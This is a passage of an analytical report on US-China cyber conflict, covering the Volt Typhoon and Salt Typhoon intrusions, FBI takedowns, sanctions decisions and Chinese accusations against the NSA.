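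Joyce was blunter that November. He told a conference that China was "well beyond the bounds today of the agreement" and that its behaviour had eroded over the past year, according to C4ISRNET's *What happens when the US-China cyber agreement isn't working* (2018). He didn't give a list of cases.

The following month, prosecutors charged two Chinese men, Zhu Hua and Zhang Shilong, with hacking in association with the MSS as members of a group called APT10. According to the indictment, the group broke into firms that manage other companies' computer systems and through them reached clients in at least a dozen countries. The campaign began in about 2014 and continued after the 2015 agreement. That supports the more cynical account in Segal and Laskai, in which Beijing never meant to give up commercial espionage and only wanted to stop getting caught.

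They also suggest, less cynically, that Chinese officials may have decided they had little left to gain by honouring the deal as Washington imposed tariffs, restricted Chinese investment and shut out Chinese telecommunications companies. Joyce's dating of the decline fits this quite well, although the theft was itself one of the reasons for the tariffs. Both accounts could be partly true. The MSS may have carried on quietly from the start and grown bolder as relations got worse.

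In either case, American leverage was strongest in September 2015. Xi wanted a successful visit, the sanctions were ready, and Washington could drop them in return for a promise. After the visit, punishing a violation would have meant reopening the whole dispute on evidence that was usually secret or ambiguous. Two weeks after the summit, Bejtlich predicted that Obama would not sanction any Chinese hackers before leaving office, and that private security firms would be left to tell the public whether China was cheating. He was right about the sanctions and largely right about the firms. The later tariffs imposed a far greater cost, but they covered so many other complaints that China could not have ended them just by reining in its hackers.

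Segal and Laskai wanted Washington to lead its allies in jointly blaming China and then sanctioning the companies that profited. In July 2021, the United States and its allies blamed the MSS for the Microsoft Exchange break-ins, but the allies did not announce any sanctions. It's not clear that those break-ins violated the 2015 agreement, because the hackers got into a huge number of mail servers at all sorts of organisations, and no one showed that they did it to help Chinese companies. An indictment that prosecutors unsealed on the day of the joint accusation was better evidence of a violation. It accused four men, three of them MSS officers, of stealing trade secrets and research from companies and universities between 2011 and 2018.

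## How did the two governments handle the Volt Typhoon intrusions into US infrastructure?

Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state group, got into the networks of American water, power, transport and communications companies but, as far as anyone has said in public, never shut anything down. The intrusions wouldn't have broken even the infrastructure pledge that Obama and Xi did not make in 2015, because it would reportedly have banned only crippling attacks. American officials still found them more alarming than the theft of the OPM files, because a foreign government has few reasons to be inside a water company's network unless it wants to be able to interfere with the water supply.

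### Why hack a water company?

A small water utility has little that a foreign intelligence service would want to read apart from billing records and some engineering drawings, but its network may offer a route to the pumps. Engineers distinguish between information technology (IT), which includes the office computers that handle email and bills, and operational technology (OT), the equipment that opens valves and trips circuit breakers. Most of the secrets a hacker might want are in the IT, but a hacker who wants to cause an outage needs to reach the OT, or at least know how to get there.

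The distinction isn't perfect, because a port's computers might show what military cargo is moving, and a communications company carries other people's private messages. In *Major Cyber Incident*, a case study for a European database of cyber incidents, Bamber and Shelley (2026) still call Volt Typhoon's activity a long-running espionage campaign. They add that analysts think it was preparing to disrupt vital services in a conflict over Taiwan, a self-governing island that China claims and the United States helps to arm.

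### What investigators found

Microsoft and the American, British, Canadian, Australian and New Zealand governments disclosed the intrusions on 24 May 2023. According to Bamber and Shelley, the hackers had been breaking into organisations on the US mainland and on Guam since mid-2021. Guam, an American island in the western Pacific, has large military bases that would matter a great deal in a war over Taiwan. Microsoft concluded, with medium confidence, that the hackers wanted to be able to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia in a future crisis.

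Rob Joyce, who accused China in 2018 of breaking the 2015 agreement, later ran the NSA's cybersecurity work and testified to Congress after leaving the agency. In *Joyce Written Statement* (2024), he said the government found the intrusions by combining foreign intelligence with what private companies could see. Eleven of the largest internet and telecommunications companies put their names to the May 2023 warning. Outsiders can check some of what the companies saw, but not the intelligence.

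By 7 February 2024, CISA and its partner agencies had confirmed intrusions in the communications, energy, transport and water sectors. In some networks, the hackers had kept their access for at least five years. Some of the victims were small organisations with weak security that served a larger organisation or an important location.

The hackers typically got in through a flaw in a router or firewall, stole an administrator's password, and then logged in much as an employee would. They used tools already on the victim's computers, so there was little malicious software to find. In some cases they may have kept to office hours to avoid setting off alarms.

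Nobody has published a reliable count of the victims. In March 2024 the NSA was still finding new ones, according to Government Executive's *U.S. still finding victims of advanced China-linked hacking campaign, NSA official says* (2024). SecurityWeek's *China Admitted to Volt Typhoon Cyberattacks on US Critical Infrastructure* reports that one known intrusion into the electric grid lasted 300 days in 2023.

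### How officials inferred the purpose

The hackers' inactivity was important evidence that they were not there simply to spy. After stealing passwords they mostly went quiet, and investigators at private firms did not see them copying out files. They returned periodically to check that the passwords still worked. At one organisation they probably copied the password database from three servers over four years.

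CISA says the hackers also tested whether manufacturers' default passwords would give them access to operational technology (OT), the equipment that controls physical machinery. In one confirmed case, they had moved into a control system and could have reached another. The American agencies reached their conclusion with high confidence, more than Microsoft had expressed nine months earlier.

The evidence supports some parts of that conclusion better than others. The access clearly could have allowed disruption in at least a few places, and years of password collecting are hard to explain unless the hackers wanted to keep that option. But China's leaders may not have decided yet whether they would ever order an attack, or what would prompt one. American military hackers keep the same option open, and armed forces plan many attacks that they never carry out.

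Later evidence has strengthened the case that the group's purpose is sabotage. Dragos, an industrial security company that has investigated several of these intrusions, found that during 2025 the group began interacting directly with devices connected to operational technology (OT) networks and stealing sensor and operational data. Hackers also took mapping data that utilities use to run their systems, according to The Record's *Researchers warn Volt Typhoon still embedded in US utilities*. Sensor readings from a substation are mainly useful to someone who wants to know how to break it, although stealing information looks a bit more like espionage than the group's earlier behaviour did. Dragos sells protection against this threat, so its more general warnings call for some caution.

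### Advisories, hearings and phone calls

Washington had avoided formally blaming China for the OPM theft, but it named China as responsible for the Volt Typhoon intrusions on the day it disclosed them. One likely reason is that private companies and local governments run most of the networks at risk, and they couldn't look for the hackers until someone told them what to look for. The February 2024 advisory attributed the intrusions to China in its opening lines, and most of its 45 pages covered how to find and remove the intruders.

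Officials also took the case to Congress and the public. Christopher Wray, then FBI director, linked the group to "the defining threat of our generation". In March 2025 a House committee held a hearing titled "End the Typhoons". Prosecutors announced charges against Chinese hackers for hire the same day, according to The Cipher Brief. Those charges concerned spying on government agencies and critics of China, not hacking utilities.

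The US government gave some warnings privately. CybelAngel's *Volt Typhoon Is Still Inside US Infrastructure* recounts that the FBI telephoned the assistant general manager of the Littleton Electric Light and Water Department, a local utility. A call like this may be the only way a small utility learns that a foreign state is in its network.

The advisories continued in April 2026, when CISA and agencies from countries including Britain, Germany and Japan warned that Volt Typhoon and another group, Flax Typhoon, were using hijacked home and office devices to hide their activity (Bloomberg Government's *US Cyber Agency Warns About China Threats in Compromised Devices* (2026)).

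The American response was mild compared with how officials had described the offence. Taiwan News, summarising a *Wall Street Journal* report, says the United States had stressed that it would consider such hacking of civilian infrastructure an unacceptable provocation and even an act of war. The harshest publicly known response was a series of court-approved operations against the hackers' equipment.

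### What a takedown does

Volt Typhoon's hackers hid behind the KV Botnet, a network of hijacked devices that relayed their traffic. Most of the devices were old Cisco and NetGear routers that no longer received security updates, according to ASIS International's *FBI*. A hacker in China could connect through a router in an American home, and the victim would see what looked like ordinary local traffic.

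On 6 December 2023 a judge signed the first warrant allowing the FBI to remove the malware from these routers. *KV-botnet*, by Black Lotus Labs, describes what the hackers did next. Black Lotus Labs is the research team of the telecommunications company Lumen, and it could see some of the hackers' traffic on Lumen's network. On 8 December the hackers spent eight hours trying to take the routers back, and the next day they spent nearly ten. Within four days they had contacted 3,045 devices, including about a third of all the NetGear ProSAFE firewalls on the internet.

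They largely failed. Lumen blocked traffic to their backup servers, and by the end of January 2024 the main part of the botnet was inactive. A related cluster, which the hackers used to scan for targets, shrank from about 1,500 devices to 650. It has since grown back to more than 1,500, according to The Executive Brief's *Volt Typhoon botnet rebounds with 1,500 routers*.

But the operation only cleaned the home routers that the hackers had used to disguise themselves. A hacker who had stolen a power company's password, for example, could still use it to get back in by another route.

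In November 2024 the security company SecurityScorecard reported that Volt Typhoon had set up new servers soon after the FBI's takedown, but that it had seen no traffic moving through them until September (Axios' *China's Volt Typhoon shows signs of returning* (2024)). This suggests that the takedown gave about eight months of relief.

That estimate now looks too generous. *Silent Train* (Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, 2026) revealed a separate system for hiding the group's traffic. The researchers first saw this system in regular use in November 2023, so the hackers had a replacement running before the FBI got its first warrant. They used it more heavily after losing the botnet.

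The replacement is also much harder to shut down. For each operation, the hackers link a few hijacked devices into a chain, use it for about four hours on average, then clean up and abandon it. They can build a new chain in under two minutes, Lumen's lead researcher Michael Horka told Kapko (2026) in *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon's covert, ephemeral network*. He said the system was difficult to disrupt "because there isn't one network to take down".

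The takedown had some effect. Lumen calls it a major blow, and the hackers now spend a lot of effort hiding where they're connecting from, though they have evidently been willing to do so.

The August 2026 takedown targeted a supplier of hacking tools. The Justice Department (2026) said a state-sponsored group it calls QTFY had built and run the hacking platforms QScan and QTRouter while working for a company in Nanjing. QScan searched the internet for vulnerable devices and infected them, and QTRouter let customers send their traffic through the infected devices. The FBI's Brett Leatherman said QTFY had exploited devices in more than 130 countries (Greig, 2026, *US takes down alleged Chinese hacking tools*). The victims included hospitals, power companies and federal agencies. Leatherman also said the company sold stolen data to its government clients, so at least part of its business was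 espionage.

This time the FBI only had to seize web domains, rather than clean thousands of devices. Both platforms had the domains written into their code and relied on them to communicate and to check who was logging in. The company could presumably rewrite the code with new domains, but there's no public evidence yet on how long that would take.

The investigation behind the seizure was slow. The FBI had been looking into QTFY's infrastructure since 2018, and an early case was an attempted break-in at NASA in 2019. The hackers were still active in 2026, when they attacked the Senate. Attorney General Todd Blanche promised that such hackers "will be stopped and prosecuted", but seizing a domain does not bring anyone to trial.

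Takedowns suit a government that wants to avoid escalation, because the FBI can generally carry them out under an American judge's order without touching a computer in China. Beijing can also deny involvement without losing face, since the equipment was never officially its own.

### The meeting in Geneva

In December 2024, in the last weeks of the Biden administration, American and Chinese officials held a closed-door meeting in Geneva. *The Wall Street Journal* reported on it the following April, citing anonymous sources. According to Taiwan News's summary of that report, Wang Lei, a senior Chinese cyber official, indicated that the infrastructure intrusions resulted from American military support for Taiwan.

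Wang did not say that China was responsible. The *Journal* called his remarks "indirect and somewhat ambiguous" (quoted in Schneier 2025, *China Sort of Admits to Being Behind Volt Typhoon*). A former American official told the paper that most of the US delegation took the remarks as both a tacit admission and a warning about Taiwan. Some outlets left the ambiguity out of their headlines, including SecurityWeek, which wrote that China had "admitted" the attacks.

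The Americans were startled because in earlier conversations Chinese officials had blamed the intrusions on a criminal outfit or accused Washington of having an overactive imagination, according to the Benton Institute's *In Secret Meeting, China Acknowledged Role in U.S. Infrastructure Hacks*. Breaking Defense (2024) reported that Beijing had publicly dismissed the accusations as a "ploy" by American agencies to get bigger budgets. The public line didn't change after Geneva. The Foreign Ministry rejected the *Journal*'s report as a "distortion of facts", according to a *Global Times* headline that a reader posted under Schneier's article.

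Every known account of the Geneva meeting comes from the American side, and American officials already believed that China was behind Volt Typhoon, so they were inclined to hear a confession. Wang might have meant only that Washington's Taiwan policy was damaging relations in general. Still, the people who heard the remarks noticed a clear change from the usual denials and took it seriously enough to brief both the Biden White House and Trump's transition team. The meeting suggests a possible motive, but the technical evidence for China's involvement doesn't depend on it.

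Dakota Cary, a China researcher at the security company SentinelOne, told the *Journal* that Beijing may have wanted to warn the incoming Trump administration more directly about the risks of getting involved in a war over Taiwan. The warning would be roughly that Americans at home may lose power and water if American forces come to Taiwan's aid.

The Volt Typhoon hackers probably wanted an option for wartime rather than a way to send a signal. They deleted logs and rebuilt their connections every few hours, plainly trying not to be noticed. That secrecy would keep their access useful in a war, but it would defeat the purpose of a threat, which the other government has to know about. After the Americans found the intrusions, Beijing probably took advantage of the discovery by hinting at what it meant. A vague remark in a private meeting let Chinese officials warn Washington without making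 a public admission that it would have had to answer.

### Are the hackers still there?

American experts disagree about how well the effort to remove Volt Typhoon has gone. In July 2025 Kristina Walter, who ran the NSA's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, told a conference that the hackers had wanted to stay quietly in American networks for a long time and that "they really failed" (The Record). But in February 2026 Rob Lee, the chief executive of Dragos, told reporters that the group was "still very active" and that there were compromised sites in the United States and other NATO countries that "we will never find".

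They may have been talking about somewhat different things. The hackers failed to stay secret, and they must have lost access at many companies once they were exposed. Lee was talking about the companies that haven't looked for them. He said that several of the largest electricity companies could find and remove the hackers, but that many water utilities would probably never be able to. Dragos also described a second group, which it calls Sylvanite, that breaks into utilities and then hands the access to Volt Typhoon. If that's right, Volt Typhoon may be able to get back into a utility that has removed it.

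The evidence since then mostly favours Lee. Over three years, Lumen's Black Lotus Labs notified hundreds of victims of the new system, including defence contractors, satellite communications providers, and water, rail and energy organisations. Its researchers helped uncover at least four flaws that the hackers had exploited before the software's makers knew about them. Many of the targets were management systems, software that controls large numbers of other devices, so one break-in could give the hackers access to a whole company and sometimes its customers.

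Hawaii, California and Texas were the most frequent targets. This pattern fits preparation for a Pacific war reasonably well, though all three states also have plenty of ordinary infrastructure to hack. *China's 'Volt Typhoon' quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* (DiMolfetta, 2026) cites unnamed sources who said the campaign had also affected Energy Department facilities and utilities.

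Nobody can say how many utilities Volt Typhoon could disrupt today, because Lumen could see only part of the activity and notified victims may since have removed the hackers. The group very probably still has access to some utilities, and Washington seems to be planning on that assumption. In June 2026 the acting head of CISA called major disruptions to infrastructure inevitable. *Major critical infrastructure disruptions are inevitable, acting CISA chief says* (Geller, 2026) describes a shift in American strategy from preventing attacks to recovering from them. Fast recovery would also weaken the threat that the Americans heard in Geneva, since a blackout is much less frightening if it lasts an afternoon rather than a month.

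### Quiet management, or a test that hasn't come

This case can be read as support for the precedent of restraint. American officials found Chinese hackers in water systems, and had said that such hacking might amount to an act of war. They responded with advisories, phone calls and a botnet takedown, then met Chinese officials in Geneva. More than three years after the disclosure, neither government is publicly known to have used force over it. So restraint seems to extend beyond the theft of files to hacking that both sides understood, or at least strongly suspected, was preparation for war.

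The other reading is that restraint hasn't been tested yet. No American is known to have lost power or water because of Volt Typhoon, so Washington has never had to respond to an outage. Mark Montgomery, a retired rear admiral at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, argues in The Jerusalem Post's *China's cyber foothold in US infrastructure exposes major vulnerability* that the danger lies in access that Beijing could keep for a future crisis. On this view, three years without disruption don't show whether restraint would survive an attack, because the hackers were never supposed to act in peacetime.

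The second reading is stronger on the most important question here, which is what governments would do if someone used pre-positioned access. Volt Typhoon provides decent evidence of what they do when they discover such access, but very little evidence of how they would respond to its use. Beijing would be most likely to use it when a war over Taiwan had started or looked close, and by then American leaders would be weighing ships and missiles as well as a blackout.

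The intrusions could also lead American officials to mistake an accidental outage for an attack, since power grids fail for many ordinary reasons. If Hawaii lost power during a standoff over Taiwan, officials would know that Volt Typhoon had been active there, and they might have only hours to decide whether the cause was a faulty transformer or the first attack of a war.

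## How did the United States respond to the Salt Typhoon spying on telephone networks?

Salt Typhoon, another Chinese state group, broke into telephone and internet companies to spy on their customers. Unlike Volt Typhoon, which mostly stayed inactive in the networks it entered, Salt Typhoon stole a great deal of data, including communications from Donald Trump's phone. The US government publicly blamed China in late 2024 and sanctioned a Chinese company in January 2025. By the end of 2025, it had reportedly shelved a plan to sanction the MSS itself to avoid losing a trade deal.

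### What the hackers took

On 13 November 2024 the FBI and CISA announced that hackers affiliated with China had stolen records of who called whom and when from several phone companies. The hackers had also gained access to the private communications of a "limited number" of people, mostly in government or politics, and copied information about court-ordered requests from American law enforcement.

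That December, Anne Neuberger, then the deputy national security adviser for cyber, told reporters that officials believed the hackers first worked out who owned each phone and then spied on the calls and texts of the people who interested them (Tucker, 2024, *Chinese spies infiltrated yet another U.S. telecom and accessed private conversations*). Many of the affected phones were in the Washington area. The hackers collected audio as well as data from senior figures, including Trump, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Sanctions Chinese Entities for Telecoms, Treasury Hacks*.

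The wiretap systems were probably the more serious loss for American spy-catchers. A law called CALEA requires phone companies to be able to tap a line when a court orders it, so they keep systems for handling these orders. Nextgov's *US sanctions Chinese firm behind sweeping Salt Typhoon telecom hacks* (2025) reports that the hackers reached those systems at major operators. The FBI's Brett Leatherman said that the stolen records let the hackers map who was calling whom and whom the United States suspected of spying. A Chinese intelligence officer could use those records to warn agents who were under suspicion to stop, and to learn which agents probably weren't suspected.

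The group also spent most of 2024 inside one state's Army National Guard network. The National Guard is a part-time military force that governors use in emergencies and the president can call up for war. A June 2025 Department of Homeland Security memo, described in Defense One's *Salt Typhoon hacks into National Guard systems a ‘serious escalation,’ experts warn* (2025), reported the intrusion without naming the state. The hackers took administrators' credentials, network diagrams and soldiers' personal information. They also collected the network's traffic with its counterparts in every other state and at least four territories.

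This part of the case comes close to pre-positioning, because a saboteur could use the same credentials. In at least one state, the Guard defends local networks directly. Most of the experts who called the breach an escalation worked for security companies, and nobody has reported any damage. But it's harder to be sure that espionage was the only purpose here than with the politicians' phones.

### How many companies and countries

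The official counts grew over nine months.

| Date | What officials said |
|---|---|
| Early December 2024 | At least eight US telecom companies and dozens of countries |
| 27 December 2024 | Nine US telecom companies |
| 27 August 2025 | At least 200 US organisations and 80 countries |

The August figures come from Leatherman's interview with *The Washington Post*, reprinted in the Daily Herald's *FBI warns Chinese hacking campaign has expanded, reaching 80 countries*. DiMolfetta's *Salt Typhoon hackers targeted over 80 countries, FBI says* reports that the FBI also warned at least 600 organisations that the hackers were interested in their systems. The hackers did not necessarily get into all of them.

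The list of known targets grew partly because searching improved. Officials identified the ninth company only after they had told the industry what to look for. Neuberger warned that the full extent of the spying might never be known because the hackers had erased their tracks and companies had kept poor logs, according to The Record's *US adds 9th telecom company to list of known Salt Typhoon targets*.

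### Blaming China and sanctioning a contractor

Newspapers first reported the spying in the late summer and autumn of 2024. The FBI and CISA then confirmed that they were investigating hackers affiliated with China. On 3 December CISA (2024) and its partners, including agencies in Australia, Canada and New Zealand, published advice on securing communications networks. As with Volt Typhoon, officials needed private companies to search for the hackers. China denied responsibility.

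On 17 January 2025, three days before President Biden left office, the Treasury sanctioned Sichuan Juxinhe Network Technology, a cybersecurity company that it said had been directly involved in the intrusions and had strong ties to the MSS. The Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Company Associated with Salt Typhoon* (2025) also announced sanctions on Yin Kecheng, a Shanghai hacker affiliated with the MSS, whom officials connected to a separate breach of the Treasury's own network. In that breach, hackers opened thousands of files on hundreds of computers.

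The legal basis for both was the order that Obama had signed in April 2015 and never used against Chinese hackers. Biden had just amended it. Such sanctions were fairly routine by then. In the previous ten months, the Treasury had imposed them on three other Chinese companies linked to hacking. A contractor in Sichuan that works for Chinese intelligence probably has few American assets or customers to lose, so the formal accusation may have mattered more than the financial penalty.

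The Trump administration at first continued this approach. On 5 March 2025 it sanctioned another hacker, Zhou Shuai, according to the Treasury Department's *Treasury Sanctions China-based Hacker* (2025). The same day, prosecutors unsealed indictments of Zhou and Yin, and the State Department offered up to $2 million for information leading to their arrest or conviction. But the Treasury Department had linked Yin to the breach of the department itself, not to the breaches of the phone companies, so these actions added little to the response to Salt Typhoon.

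### The review that stopped

The government's Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and outside experts set up in 2022 to study major incidents, also began an inquiry in late 2024. On 20 January 2025, the day Trump took office, the acting homeland security secretary ended the memberships of all the department's advisory committees, including the board. He cited the "misuse of resources", according to Cybersecurity Dive. Because the order covered every committee, it probably wasn't aimed at the Salt Typhoon inquiry.

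Axios' *Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench* (2025) reports that a dismissed member said the review was still in its early stages, and a former member said any successors would likely have to start from scratch. The dismissals had "significantly impacted" an important investigation, according to a letter of 29 January published by the Senate Homeland Security Committee (2025). Seven months later, American agencies and their allies still described how the hackers first got into networks as a "critical information gap", which the board might have helped to fill.

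### The thirteen-country advisory

That admission appeared in the NSA, CISA and FBI's *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (2025), a technical warning that agencies from thirteen countries issued on 27 August. The countries included Germany, Japan, Italy, Spain and America's closest intelligence partners. The agencies named Sichuan Juxinhe and two other Chinese companies as suppliers to the PLA and the MSS. They wrote that data from phone companies, hotels and transport firms could let Chinese intelligence follow its targets' communications and movements around the world.

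Leatherman argued that Salt Typhoon was not ordinary spying. He said the contractors could choose their own targets and so had hacked far too many organisations in too many industries, "well outside the norms of cyberspace operations". Rogers had wondered in 2015 whether espionage becomes something else past a certain size, and Leatherman's answer was roughly that it does when nobody limits the targets. The United States is not well placed to make this argument, since Edward Snowden's leaks showed the NSA collecting phone records in bulk. The most obvious harm also came from spying on presidential candidates and counterintelligence wiretaps, which are traditional targets of espionage.

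### New rules for phone companies, and their repeal

In January 2025 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that telecom companies had to secure their networks better and certify every year that they had a plan for managing cyber risks. Neuberger had lobbied for such a rule, arguing that voluntary practices were inadequate. She said officials would feel more confident that the hackers were gone once companies met minimum standards.

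The FCC repealed the ruling on 20 November 2025 in a party-line vote, according to The Record's *FCC spikes Biden-era cyber regulations prompted by Salt Typhoon telecom breaches* (2025). The FCC (2025) concluded that the ruling had misread CALEA and was too broad and vague to work. It preferred to rely on companies' voluntary commitments and on narrower rules it had adopted, such as a requirement that operators of undersea cables have cybersecurity plans. The one dissenter replied in *Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez* (2025) that the attack had shown how few incentives companies have to fix their weaknesses.

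The commission may have been right about the law, but Gomez has the stronger argument about security. The thirteen countries' agencies had seen the hackers exploit only flaws that were already public, including one in Cisco equipment that dated from 2018. At one company, a single administrator's account had access to more than 100,000 routers. The government had received a warning of a "perilous" situation in the national telecom networks about two years before the hacking came to light, according to *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026).

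Efforts to shut out Chinese carriers also left gaps. In August 2026 a House investigation found that three state-owned Chinese telecom firms still had equipment, data-centre space and network connections in the United States (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds*). One firm's network appeared in routes to Salt Typhoon's servers, but that doesn't prove the firm helped, since internet traffic crosses many companies' networks.

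### The sanctions that didn't happen

On 3 December 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that the administration had planned to sanction the MSS and contractors it used over Salt Typhoon, but had put the plan on hold. Current and former American officials told the paper that the aim was to avoid undermining the truce Trump and Xi had reached in October. Firstpost's *US halts plans to sanction China's spy agency* (2025) gives the fullest retelling. The Reuters summary in Malay Mail's *Washington pauses punishing Chinese hackers on rare earths deal* (2025) adds that the administration would not enact major new export controls against China either.

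The newspaper's sources said that the goal of China policy was now "stability", at least until the United States depended less on Chinese rare earths. Trump also didn't want to jeopardise a visit to Beijing planned for April 2026. The White House had given Stephen Miller, its deputy chief of staff, the job of making sure that no department threatened the thaw. Miller got the job after Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, complained that a White House memo raising concerns about the Chinese technology company Alibaba had blindsided him.

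Officials who favoured a harder line were frustrated. Some thought Trump was willing to sacrifice national security for trade deals, according to doi.dk's *Sources* (2025). Zack Cooper of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, worried that these were "simply concessions masquerading as strategy".

This account comes entirely from unnamed officials who spoke to one newspaper. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, and the White House did not immediately respond to its questions. The Treasury declined to comment to Axios. An unnamed official told Axios that the administration wanted good trade relations "without compromising on our national and economic security", which neither confirms nor denies the story. If some of the sources opposed the decision, they had a reason to make it look like a surrender.

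Still, the account is believable. There's no public sign that Washington has sanctioned the ministry since, though that would also be true if the plan had never got very far. The better evidence is that the two governments openly made a similar bargain. In September 2025 Washington announced a rule extending its trade restrictions to many affiliates of blacklisted Chinese companies. On 30 October it agreed to delay the rule for a year as part of the deal in which China postponed its newest rare-earth controls, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Delays 50% Sanctions Rule for China’s Rare-Earth Reprieve* (2025).

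### How rare earths raised the price

Rare earths are metals whose uses include very strong magnets for electric cars, smartphones and weapons. China is the world's largest exporter. In April 2025, during the trade war that followed Trump's tariffs, Beijing restricted exports of seven of these metals and of the magnets. In October it announced much wider controls.

The October truce suspended the wider controls for a year. China also agreed to issue general licences for exporting rare earths and several other minerals, which the White House said would effectively remove the April restrictions (Fortune, 2025). In return, the United States dropped a planned 100 per cent tariff and kept some others suspended.

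If the Treasury had then sanctioned the MSS, Beijing could have stopped issuing the licences, which would have hurt American manufacturers. The sanctions would have been largely symbolic, because a Chinese spy agency is unlikely to keep much money in American banks. They would mainly have held the Chinese state responsible, and not just a contractor. When the Treasury sanctioned Sichuan Juxinhe in January, China hadn't yet imposed the April controls.

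The effect of rare earths is hard to separate from that of the planned summit. Matt Pearl, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, noted in Axios' *How China is shackling Trump's cyber agenda* (2025) that past administrations had also softened their actions against China during economic negotiations. He added that Washington could still use indictments, visa restrictions or offensive cyber operations.

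### What Washington has done since

The truce didn't stop the two countries from penalising each other. In June 2026 China added ten American firms to an export control list and restricted 46 from government procurement, according to *US-China rare earth clash 2.0?* (Seth, 2026). In August it announced its broadest trade countermeasures since the truce. Beijing blacklisted an Arizona company, Compliance Testing, for helping with FCC measures against Chinese products, according to *Beijing launches its broadest trade retaliation since Busan truce* (2026). American efforts to keep Chinese equipment out of the market can therefore draw trade penalties too.

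The Justice Department also kept seizing tools used by Chinese state-sponsored hackers. After the QScan and QTRouter seizures in August, it announced in October that it had seized Microscan, which searched for vulnerable systems, and FishHub, which was used to send deceptive emails (Justice Department, 2026). Neither operation is known to have been a response to Salt Typhoon, which has reportedly since used the AI-based tool Artex. According to *The Justice Department rewrote its own hacking announcement two days later* (Stanciuc, 2026), the department corrected its August announcement, which had described the Senate, the Federal Reserve and NASA as victims. Two days later, it called them targets and said that the hackers had breached only some of the organisations on its list.

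Then, on 19 October 2026, the State Department sanctioned five Chinese companies connected to Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets. China promised unspecified "necessary measures" in reply, according to *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex* (2026). So trade bargaining hasn't ruled out every sanction. But these sanctions punished commercial theft, not spying on a government, and targeting a start-up and its backers was a much smaller provocation than sanctioning the MSS.

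### How this differed from the OPM case

The OPM theft and Salt Typhoon were both mainly espionage against government targets, and the OPM theft arguably gave China the more valuable files. Yet the White House never formally accused China in 2015, while in 2024 and 2025 it did so repeatedly and sanctioned a company. One reason is that officials in 2015 feared exposing secret intercepts, whereas much of the evidence about Salt Typhoon was in the phone companies' networks. Sanctions on Chinese hacking contractors had also become common by 2025.

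Timing probably also mattered. In 2015 the Obama administration had nuclear talks with Iran and a visit by Xi to protect from the start. The Biden administration was about to leave office when it sanctioned Sichuan Juxinhe, and had no such visit planned. The Trump administration reportedly became as cautious as Obama's had been once it had a truce and a summit to protect.

This caution may not last, since the officials who spoke to the *Financial Times* described it as a way to buy time until America needs fewer Chinese minerals. But it explains only why Washington held back from sanctions. The officials who leaked the debate did not describe anyone proposing military force in either case, so the lack of a military response must have had some other cause.

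## How has China responded to American intrusions?

Chinese officials say American hackers have broken into a university, an earthquake monitoring centre, the systems used to run a winter sports event and the institute that keeps the country's standard time. Beijing has responded with protests, technical reports, wanted notices and limits on buying American technology. It isn't publicly known to have gone further.

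### What Snowden revealed

The best evidence of American hacking in China still comes from an American, Edward Snowden, who gave details of NSA operations to the *South China Morning Post* in June 2013, while he was in Hong Kong. The newspaper reported that the agency had hacked Tsinghua University in Beijing, the cable operator Pacnet, and Chinese mobile phone companies, from which it took text messages. In March 2014, *The New York Times* and *Der Spiegel* reported that the NSA had also broken into servers at Huawei's headquarters. The agency wanted to learn whether Huawei worked with the Chinese military, and hoped to use the company's equipment to spy on other countries that bought it.

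Some of these targets resemble Salt Typhoon's, since both governments evidently spied through phone companies. Nothing in those reports suggests that the NSA damaged anything, so by the usual American definition this was espionage. China's foreign ministry said in 2013 that it had complained to Washington.

### The accusations since 2022

For years afterwards, Chinese security companies published very little about American hackers that the Americans hadn't already leaked. SentinelOne, an American security company, found that before the summer of 2021 the leading Chinese firms had never published a report that independently traced hacking inside China to a US group. It attributed this to policy rather than a lack of skill, and thought the firms had probably been writing such reports and withholding them since at least 2016.

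That policy changed after July 2021, when the United States and its allies blamed the MSS for the Microsoft Exchange break-ins. The state-run *Global Times* mentioned the NSA only twice in 2021 but linked it to hacking 24 times in 2022.

| When China made the charge | Alleged target | What it published |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2022 | 287 targets in 45 countries | A technical report from a private firm, Pangu Lab |
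| September 2022 | Northwestern Polytechnical University | Technical reports |
| July 2023 | Wuhan earthquake monitoring centre | Press articles only |
| April 2025 | Asian Winter Games and essential industries | The names of three alleged NSA agents |
| October 2025 | National Time Service Center | A technical report with server addresses |

Chinese evidence of American intrusions varies a lot. *Details of an NSA Hacking Operation* (Schneier, 2022) explains that Pangu Lab noticed an intrusion in 2013 but mapped the operation using NSA tools leaked by a group called the Shadow Brokers. *美相关 APT 组织分析报告* ("Analysis of US-linked hacking groups"), a report by the Chinese security company 360 Digital Security Group, attributes one group's work to the CIA and lists tools such as Athena and Grasshopper, whose names had already appeared in WikiLeaks' 2017 release of CIA files.

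The university case included some new material. Hong Kong Free Press' *China accuses US of tens of thousands of cyberattacks* (2022) reports that China's National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center blamed the NSA's hacking unit, Tailored Access Operations, and said it had exploited previously unknown software flaws. According to Pekingnology's *How Beijing determines US hacked Chinese university*, the investigators also noted that the hackers used American English and American keyboards. That's weak evidence, because a hacker from almost anywhere can type on an American keyboard. The investigators had better evidence in a file path from the hackers' side, which they said an operator had exposed by mistake.

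The earthquake case was the weakest. SentinelOne could not find the report cited in the newspaper articles. SentinelOne competes in the same industry and its tone is scornful, but it did look in the obvious places. It also suggested that China's secrecy laws probably stop Chinese firms from publishing their data, so a report with little evidence doesn't mean the hacking never happened.

### The attack on China's clock

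On 19 October 2025 the MSS accused the NSA of hacking the National Time Service Center in Xi'an, which generates and broadcasts Beijing Time. Phone networks, banks, power grids and the military all use Beijing Time to synchronise their systems. According to CGTN's *China reports seizing solid evidence of US NSA cyber intrusion* (2025), Chinese investigators said the hackers had tried to plant the means to paralyse or destroy the centre's high-precision timing system. The investigators warned that tampering with Beijing Time could cause power cuts, financial disorder and failed space launches.

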